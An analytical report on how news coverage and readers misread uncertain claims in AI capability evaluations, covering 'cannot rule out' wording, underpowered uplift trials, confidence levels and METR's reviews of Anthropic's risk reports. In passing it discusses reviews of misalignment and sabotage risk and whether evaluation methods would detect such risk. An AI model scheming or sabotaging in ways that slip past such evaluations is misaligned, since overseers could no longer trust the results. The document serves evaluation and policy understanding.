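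Some journalists reported this correctly. *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (ETV Bharat, 2026) explained that the company was no longer confident that the model was below the Critical threshold, and called the announcement a warning, not a verdict. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security) noted that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. SiliconANGLE's headline, *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026), was accurate because it included the word "may".

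Others reported a finding that OpenAI had not made. The clearest case is iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026), even though its search-engine summary correctly gave the company's position as "cannot rule out". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the phrase accurately but called it "a designation", which makes an open question sound like a formal rating.

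Two headlines also wrongly described the risk, rather than the capability, as critical. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* kept the uncertainty with the word "possible", although the newspaper that carried the story may have rewritten the headline. Constantin (2026) used the headline *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* but defined the threshold correctly in the article.

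On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. In the meantime, experts had tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it had found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI explained the finding by citing Astra's ability to discover and exploit flaws, which is the first condition for Critical. It did not claim that Astra had also met the second, so readers cannot infer from the "Critical" rating that OpenAI found the model able to carry out an entirely new kind of attack from a general goal.

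iClarified's headline had turned out to be true of the model, but it was still a misreading of what OpenAI had announced in August. Someone who reports a covered coin as heads has not read it correctly just because it later proves to be heads.

The confusion between capability and risk continued after the finding. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", although it had correctly called Critical a capability threshold two paragraphs earlier. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) again used "Critical" only for the capability.

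### Other models that developers treated as dangerous

Readers can take the same uncertainty as a sign that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, and Claude Opus 4 is an example. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the step as precautionary and says the company might return to weaker protections if further tests showed that they were sufficient.

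TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* said that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* referred to the model "reaching ASL-3". Both added that Anthropic could not rule the danger out, so neither misled anyone who read on. But a reader who stopped at the first clause would have concluded from TechRepublic that the model was below the threshold and from Obsolete that it was above it.

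The test results were also mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the capability out, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as a reason to test further. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. On a set of 33 knowledge questions, it beat experts on 17, which was below the level of concern of 27.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic has since done the same with Opus 5.5 and its CB-1 threshold. In all these cases, the developer put safeguards in place for a capability that remains unproven.

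Google DeepMind sets an early-warning alert below each of its critical capability levels. When Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for cyberattacks in 2025, Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months. The alert is a forecast about later models, so a reader who takes it to mean that Google "cannot rule out" the capability in the current model has misread it.

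Sometimes a developer does rule a capability out, but only by judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic warned on its policy page that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage so that it would not depend on that determination alone.

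### How far to raise the probability

How much a reader should learn from the phrase depends on when developers use it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the phrase if the capability exists ÷ chance of the phrase if it does not)

Suppose a reader gives a new model a 10% chance of having the capability, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the developer would use the phrase for 90% of models that have the capability. (For the rest, it would either announce the capability outright or miss it.) The answer then turns on how often the developer uses the phrase for models that lack the capability:

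| Share of models without the capability that get the phrase | Reader's probability after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 11% |

"Cannot rule out" is a serious warning from a developer that rarely says it, but it gives the reader almost no information if the developer says it about nearly every new model. Even when the developer rarely says it, there is a one-in-three chance that the model lacks the capability.

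Astra belongs near the top of this table. OpenAI had tested earlier models for the same capability and placed them at High, so the phrase was not routine. The company also paused work and delayed a release, which it would be unlikely to do for a remote possibility. But it had tested the model for only a few days, and a reader could not yet assume that the model had the capability.

Biology looks more like the bottom row, because tests that used to rule a capability out no longer can. Epoch AI found that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. In its card for Opus 4, Anthropic gave the average score of human experts as its level of concern on one virology exam. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had judged safe enough for weaker protections, had already passed that level. Once every new model passes it, the developer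 can't use the exam to rule out a dangerous capability, whether or not the model has one.

Past cases don't yet help readers much in choosing a row. The September finding confirmed the suspicion about Astra, but one case does not establish how often such suspicions prove right. A reader's estimate should also depend on what they already knew. Someone who had put Astra at 50% after reading about the break-in at Hugging Face should end up higher than someone who started at 10%, even after both saw the same announcement.

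### What "no significant effect" leaves open

After an uplift study, researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they saw between people with the model and people without it. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, they conventionally call the difference statistically significant. "No significant effect" therefore means that chance alone could fairly easily produce a difference that large. A study can get this result because the model has no effect, or because the study was too small to detect one.

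Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. A study with 36% power to detect a doubling will miss a real doubling 64% of the time.

Three trials of uplift in biology illustrate this. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with GPT-4. Anthropic ran a smaller trial for the Opus 4 card. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial that CSIS cited. In each trial, the comparison group could use the internet but not an AI model.

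| Trial | Design and sample | Effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Written tasks; 50 experts and 50 students | +0.88 points out of 10 for experts, +0.25 for students | None stated in the text |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plan; groups of 8 to 10 | Average score 63% with Opus 4, 25% without | ±13 points on each score, with ± undefined |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Eight weeks of laboratory work; 153 novices | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

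Such trials are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one.

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence of tasks. With about 75 people in each group, that would have given them a 90% chance of finding a significant effect. The tasks proved much harder than they expected, and only nine people finished, four with AI and five without. At that rate, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

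A reader who hears only "no significant effect" should therefore change their mind less than the phrase suggests. If AI made no difference, a trial like this would report no significant effect about 95% of the time. If AI doubled the odds, it would do so 64% of the time. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50% to 40%:

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

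For a tripling, the same calculation gives 22%.

The interval is more informative than the phrase "no significant effect". It runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The data are therefore consistent with the model lowering a novice's chance of success, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it, but they count against a fivefold increase.

The trial gave clearer evidence about how many novices would succeed with AI. In an accompanying survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish. Four of the 77 people in that group did, or about 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. The prediction was far too high for volunteers like these, but a reader who sees only "no significant effect" would not learn that.

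People who changed their estimates because of the trial were therefore not misreading it. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), reported that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk because of the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

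Hong and colleagues also looked for smaller effects by pooling all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would have been, because they chose the method after the trial, when they had seen how few people finished. But it suggests some benefit, as do the records of how far each volunteer got, which show the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

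The result of such a trial depends on both the model and its users. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, and heavy users did no better than light users on the one task where the researchers could compare them. More practised users might have gained more. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about models from late 2026.

It also does not contradict the large effects found in studies done on a computer, which do not test laboratory skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87).

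### The GPT-4 study and its critics

OpenAI concluded in January 2024 that GPT-4 offered "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. The model is long out of date, but the dispute over the result is still instructive. "At most" sets an upper limit, which a non-significant test cannot establish. Readers would need the upper end of a confidence interval, which the text of the study does not give. OpenAI said it had enough participants to detect only very large effects.

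The company had also made significance harder to reach by comparing the groups on many measures and applying a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each one has to meet a 0.5% threshold. The correction reduces the risk of false positives from running many tests. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

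Marcus argued that this was the test that mattered, because the study had one main question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and so OpenAI did not need to correct for multiple comparisons. He also pointed out that no study can prove an effect is zero, but that the press had taken the result as reassurance.

Marcus's case for a single main test is persuasive, but one of his supporting arguments is too strong. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and he compared this to five coins all landing heads, a 1-in-32 chance. However, the five results are not independent, because the same 25 people in each group did all five tasks. If one group happened to contain more capable people, it would tend to do better on every task.

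Another of his examples illustrates how little a small trial can show. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. That is four times the rate, but if GPT-4 made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to it about 17% of the time.

The study may also overstate the danger. Walsh (2024) noted the criticism of OpenAI's statistics but added that even "mild uplift" could be too strong a description, because the experiment measured access to information, not the ability to make anything.

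### Close to a line

Anthropic's trial found a large difference, but it was hard to tell which side of the company's risk threshold it fell on. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic judged "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The uncertainty in the scores supports this judgement, though a reader who compared only the two numbers might think the company had contradicted its own rule.

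The amount of uncertainty depends on what "±" means, which the card doesn't define. Assuming each group had nine people, if ±13 is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores varied, the 95% interval for the uplift from Opus 4 runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If ±13 is a 95% margin on the average, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8.

Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had an uplift of 1.70 times, and Anthropic concluded that it did not meet the ASL-3 bar. The trial supports that conclusion under the first meaning of the undefined "±", which puts the top of the interval at about 2.5. Under the second meaning, the top is about 3.0, and the trial alone could not rule out an uplift above 2.8.

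### Zero successes in twenty attempts

Evaluators often run a model on a difficult task and see it fail every time. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A model that has failed 20 times out of 20 could still succeed in up to about 14% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 78% chance of at least one success. When a model fails every time in a larger number of attempts, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so evaluators need about 300 straight failures to bring it down to 1%.

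Weak elicitation raises the limit. Suppose a determined attacker with good tools would succeed twice as often as the evaluators. Twenty failures by the evaluators would then be consistent with an attacker success rate of up to about 28%. The gap can be much larger. In 2024, Google's Project Zero repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better tools, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

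"The model never succeeded" therefore describes the test results. It contradicts a claim that the model usually succeeds under the same conditions, but it doesn't show that the model cannot do the task.

### Where a phrase directs attention

The wording of an uncertain claim can affect whether readers think about the evidence for it or against it. The psychologists Teigen and Brun found that "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" led people to opposite recommendations about a treatment. They also asked people to complete sentences containing such phrases. People mostly gave reasons why the event would happen when the sentence began with a phrase like "it is possible", and reasons why it would not when it began with one like "it is uncertain".

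OpenAI could have written on 7 August that it had not established Critical capabilities in Astra, which would have been just as true as "cannot rule out". If Teigen and Brun's result carries over, more readers would then have thought about what the tests had not shown, and fewer about what Astra might be able to do. ETV Bharat avoided the problem by reporting that OpenAI had neither confirmed the capability nor ruled it out.

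Writers face the same choice when describing the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. Active Site, which ran the trial, wrote for general readers in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that there was no significant advantage but that the results suggested "a positive trend". Both descriptions fit the data, but a journalist who quoted only one would focus readers on either the lack of a substantial increase or the positive trend.

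"No significant effect" can also mislead readers because outside statistics "significant" means large or important. But training in statistics does not prevent people from misreading the phrase. In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) described a study in which one group of cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5, then asked which group of patients in the study had lived longer on average. The correct answer was the first group. When the difference was not statistically significant, far fewer medical researchers gave that answer, and many chose the option that the groups had not differed. People without statistical training were much less affected.

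The mistake also appears in published research. *Scientists Rise Up Against Statistical Significance* (Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, 2019) drew on surveys of 791 articles in five journals, about half of which wrongly interpreted a non-significant result as showing no effect. None of this evidence concerns AI, but the uplift trials use the same statistics and the same wording. The raw figures, 5.2% and 6.6% with nine successes in total, may be more useful to a policymaker than an expert's one-line conclusion.

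### Precaution and explanation

Developers have good reasons to act before they have proof. The laboratory trial took eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out while it ran. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between the end of training and a release, so they cannot wait for a trial of each model. Safeguards also take months to develop, as the trial's co-author noted in the METR article, so a company that started on them only after a trial had shown a danger would be months late.

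Anthropic gave similar reasons for its decision on Opus 4. The closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it, and acting early gave the company time to find faults in its protections. In a later review of its policy, Anthropic said the policy had led it to develop stronger safeguards. OpenAI made a statistical version of the argument in 2024, saying that the usual tests guard against false alarms, but that when the question is whether a model is dangerous, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

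Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and that the limits on access would hold back some of the people who defend computer systems. These drawbacks give developers who say "cannot rule out" a reason to keep testing, as OpenAI did, instead of leaving the question open indefinitely.

Critics also complain that company reports list test results and then declare a model safe enough without explaining how the results support that conclusion. Anthropic, for example, concluded that Sonnet 4 remained below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons. Yet the model scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, which put it in the zone where Anthropic's own rules called for further evaluation. It also beat the human experts' average on the virology exam. Anthropic had other evidence,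 including outside experts' judgement that Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker than Opus 4. But a model weaker than Opus 4 could still be dangerous, particularly since Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was.

Published thresholds do not always help readers interpret a result. Anthropic's uplift trial also had an upper threshold, under which an uplift of 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have meant significant additional risk. The internet group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score with the model would have been an uplift of only 4 times. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, reaching 0.8 would have required a score of 105%. Anthropic may have chosen these thresholds before it knew how well the internet group would do. Given that group's score, no result with the model could have reached them, so falling short of them was no evidence of safety.

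## A probability and the confidence placed in it

The quality of a developer's evidence does not determine whether its estimate is right, so readers need to know both how probable the danger is and how well the evidence supports that estimate. A confidence statement describes the strength of the evidence, but often in words that sound like a probability.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that statements of confidence are most useful when they tell readers how much new information might change an estimate. Suppose two developers each put the probability that a model has a dangerous ability at 5%. One has tested the model for months and expects further tests to leave the figure between 4% and 6%. The other plans a test next week, which it thinks has a 23% chance of raising the figure to 20% and a 77% chance of cutting it to 0.5%. Both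 are right to say 5% today, but only the second has much reason to wait for further test results.

Friedman and Zeckhauser discuss the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, American officials gave probabilities ranging from 30% or 40% to 95% that bin Laden was in the compound, and Obama found the discussion confusing. They argue that a president can always condense such a range into one probability to make a decision, but also needs to know whether more intelligence would change that probability.

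"Confidence" can mean more than one thing. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would change in response to new information. Each separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. A developer who writes only "low confidence" leaves readers to guess which of the three the developer means.

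### Mistaking confidence for probability

In January 2025 the CIA said it had judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of Covid-19 was more likely than a natural one. Someone who hears "low confidence" as "unlikely" will think the CIA favoured a natural origin. Leaving out "low confidence" makes a tentative judgement sound like a firm finding.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a "low confidence, low precision" guess that AI was making Anthropic's staff work about 1.55 times as fast. The label means that the figure could easily be revised in either direction, not that a speed-up is unlikely or that the true figure is probably below 1.55.

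People can also mistake "high confidence" for "very likely". If evaluators run a model on the same attack 1,000 times and see 50 successes, they can be highly confident that its success rate is about 5%. But if a headline described them only as "highly confident" about the attack, the attack would sound much more likely to succeed than it is. For this reason, the IPCC tells its authors not to interpret confidence levels as probabilities.

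Readers are sometimes right to infer a probability from a statement of confidence. If a developer has "high confidence that the model lacks this ability" and gives no figure, it clearly thinks the ability is improbable. Confusion arises when a sentence contains both a probability and a confidence level. American intelligence rules have forbidden analysts to combine the two this way since 2015.

*There is a 60% probability, but I am 70% certain* (Løhre and Teigen, 2016) takes its title from a sentence of this kind. Løhre and Teigen found that people put more trust in an estimate of how long a task would take when the speaker said "there is an X% probability" than when the speaker said "I am X% certain". People also thought a lower percentage was enough to recommend action when the wording was impersonal. Fox and Ülkümen ran their experiment on rain in reply to this paper and found that the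 wording had a similar effect.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% probability that a model can complete an attack, and a 70% probability that her analysis is sound. It is tempting to multiply the two and report 42%. But that leaves out the cases where her analysis is unsound. If *q* is the probability of the ability in those cases, then

overall probability = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × q

The result is 42% if *q* is zero and 72% if *q* is one. If a faulty analysis gives no evidence either way and the reader's best guess is still 60%, the total stays at 60%. Doubt about an analysis lowers the probability only if the reader has reason to think the estimate is too high.

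### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR assesses how large the risk is separately from how well Anthropic has shown it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's new rating of "low" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

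These views are compatible, because a "low" rating can be correct and still be weak evidence if the methods behind it would often give that rating even when the risk is high. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader starts with a 20% probability that the risk is high, and that Anthropic's methods produce a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low. If they would also do so 70% of the time when the risk is high, the rating reduces the reader's probability only to about 16%. If they would do so just 10% of the time when the risk is high, the rating reduces it to under 3%.

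Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. If the next models are much more capable and the safeguards stay the same, the main reason for METR's "low" estimate will be weaker, even if nobody has found a new sign of misalignment.

METR questioned the argument in Anthropic's risk report but agreed with its risk rating as a best guess, so it would be wrong to say that METR endorsed the report or rejected the rating. Zvi Mowshowitz covered both points in a heading: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low" (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), though "affirms" is rather strong for a best guess. The review was not an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.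 Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing.

METR's May review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report is even easier to misread. METR agreed that the risk was "very low" but found that the section did not adequately support that rating. Quoted alone, this criticism sounds like a claim that the risk was higher. METR had other grounds for agreeing, including its own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

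METR objected most to how Anthropic used a survey of its own staff. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. An updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took account of Anthropic's planned changes but kept the same verdict on the support for Anthropic's argument.

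In November METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August report, this time with access to extensive internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but added that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

| Review | Risk in question | METR's view of the risk | METR's reservation |
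|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research | Very low | Anthropic's evidence does not establish this |
| October 2026 | Misalignment | Low, as a best guess | The report is far from adequate for ruling misalignment out |
| November 2026 | Automated research | Low | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

Readers will think METR has approved Anthropic's reports three times if they read only the third column, or condemned them three times if they read only the fourth.

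METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 drew differing headlines. METR (2026) found the evidence in the report "generally clearly represented". PulseAugur headlined an automated summary with METR finding the risk low but urging deeper analysis. FoxxeLabs' *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review* presented the review as an evaluation that had uncovered dangerous behaviour. METR was reviewing Anthropic's account of the model, so a criticism of that account was not a new finding about the model. Both sites are obscure, and two headlines do not show how common such mistakes are.

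### "Closer to 1.3x or 3x"

A judgement interval expresses a belief and some of the doubt about it as a pair of numbers. For example, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR "would not be surprised" if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

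METR also calculated a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the rate of improvement on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate. The interval is similar to METR's range of 1.3 to 3, but that range was a judgement and did not come from a formula. thezvi quoted METR's wording correctly but labelled the range of 1.3 to 3 a "CI" in his own summary. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) kept the 95% with the right interval, but said of the judgement that the true figure could lie between 1.3 and 3, although METR had not presented those numbers as limits.

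METR did not say how likely it thought the true value was to fall inside the range. This omission matters most to readers interested in extreme cases. The table below assumes that METR's beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on roughly a doubling.

| Probability that the true figure is between 1.3 and 3 | Probability of no speed-up at all | Probability of more than a fourfold speed-up |
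|---|---|---|
| 95% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | About 2% | About 2% |
| 50% | About 14% | About 13% |

"Would not be surprised" is probably closer to the middle row than to the top one, because people are usually surprised when something they gave a one-in-forty chance happens. But this is a guess about what METR meant, and METR could have made it unnecessary by adding a percentage.

The judgement interval is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which, like the bootstrap intervals around METR's time horizons, leaves out doubts about what the data represent. As Infobae reported, the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also thought its figure might be too low if AI went on to automate more of the research. A judgement can take all of this into account, but readers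 can't see how much each consideration affected it.

METR also estimated, again with much uncertainty, that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. This figure is AI's share of the speed-up, but a careless reader could take it for 80% confidence that AI was responsible. If progress has doubled in speed, AI supplied about four fifths of the increase, and without it Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times the old rate.

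Anthropic's safety policy also uses a doubling as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's central estimate is almost exactly at that threshold, so neither "above 2" nor "below 2" conveys it well. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion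 that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

### Evidence that readers cannot see

Outsiders can recalculate METR's time horizons but not the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they concealed. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted material.

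Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up. That motive is reasonable, and it would apply whether the hidden evidence made the acceleration look larger or smaller. Readers therefore have little reason to assume that the redacted parts are worse than the published ones, or that they contain nothing important.

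Full publication would not have settled the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Some of the unredacted evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

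Because of the redactions, readers can hardly be more confident in the estimate than they are in METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) examined the grounds for trusting METR. The organization takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees owned shares in Anthropic at the time. But it depends on Anthropic for access, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR's updated rules would require someone in that position to step aside.

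Soon afterwards, OpenAI published richer data about its own research and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar metric, Mother Jones reported. Perhaps AI was helping Anthropic more, or perhaps the two organisations measured different things. An outside statistician could begin to find out which if both sets of data were available, but most of one set is missing. Readers can therefore see that the results differ but not why, and should be less confident in the figure of two.

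### What a median hides

Researchers who have no direct data often ask experts for estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from December 2025, divides cyberattacks into steps and estimates how AI changes factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. Nine experts supplied estimates in a two-round Delphi study, in which participants first answer separately, then see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The second round lets them correct misunderstandings, but their estimates may also converge simply because they dislike disagreeing with the group.

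Researchers commonly summarise a panel by its median, the middle answer. This protects the result from one wild guess but can conceal a split. Take two imaginary panels of nine experts, who estimate the probability that a model could complete an attack:

| Panel | Estimates (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5% | 5% |
| Divided | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 5% | 26% |

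Both medians are 5%, but in the divided panel four of the nine experts think the attack has at least a 40% chance of working. If the researchers had recruited one more pessimist in place of the expert who answered 1%, the median would have been 40%. A reader who sees only "5%" would not know how much it depended on who was on the panel.

Splitting an attack into steps can make disagreement among experts even harder to see. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half the experts think each step has a 50% chance of success, and the other half think 90%. The first group should give the whole attack a 3% chance (0.5^5) and the second group 59% (0.9^5). Averaging the estimates at each step gives 70%, and multiplying those averages gives 17%, which matches neither group's estimate. Publishing each expert's estimate for the whole attack would reveal the split.

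Disagreement about existential catastrophe from AI is wider still. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability at 0.1% and a group of worried experts put it at 25%, which is 250 times higher. Research from November 2026 found that language models, by contrast, tend to put existential risk near 10%. Someone who gets that answer from several chatbots could easily mistake it for an expert consensus, though none exists.

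Agreement among chatbots is weaker evidence than it appears, because developers train them on much of the same text and their estimates are therefore not independent. One possible explanation for a figure near 10% is that the models blend the views of two camps, neither of which believes it. The average of 0.1% and 25%, for example, is about 12.5%.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at CSET, thinks that a single probability is the wrong tool when ignorance outweighs chance. He proposes dividing a judgement into the weight of evidence that an event will happen (C), the weight of evidence that it will not (N), and an uncommitted remainder for what nobody knows (I). The three add up to 1. Then

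belief = C

plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Belief, in this technical sense, is the share of the evidence that supports the event. Plausibility is the share that does not count against it. If 0.2 of the evidence favours a catastrophe, 0.5 counts against it and 0.3 is uncommitted, the belief is 0.2 and the plausibility is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know of only one face with a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might all have stars. If you had to name a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen.

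Belief and plausibility correspond quite closely to phrases from earlier in this report. When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability, it means that the capability's plausibility is too high to ignore, which can be true even when the belief is close to zero. The two measures can also express exactly the uncertainty of the evaluator who was 70% sure of her 60% estimate. If the other 30% counts as ignorance, the belief that the model can complete the attack is 0.42 and the plausibility is 0.72, the same limits as before. Lohn applies this kind of discount to experts who are only partly reliable, and a reader could apply it to a conclusion that rests on redacted evidence.

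Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they have no evidence against it and are otherwise ignorant, their combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If each is instead certain that the remaining 85% or 80% counts against a catastrophe, a standard method called Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 0.042. The first result is almost eight times the second, even though the experts are just as certain of a catastrophe in both cases, so it is worth also asking each expert how strong the evidence against one is.

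But the method's result depends on how the weights are turned into a probability. Lohn divides C by C + N, which ignores the uncommitted part. For weights of 0.2 for catastrophe, 0.5 against and 0.3 uncommitted, this gives about 29%. Another common rule splits the uncommitted part evenly and gives 35%. When the uncommitted part is large, the choice of rule largely determines the probability. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the worried experts could both give catastrophe a weight of 0.0005, if the sceptics put 0.4995 against it and left 0.5 uncommitted, while the worried experts put 0.0015 against it and left 0.998 uncommitted. Lohn's rule would then give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference. The even split would give about 25% and 50%, a twofold difference.

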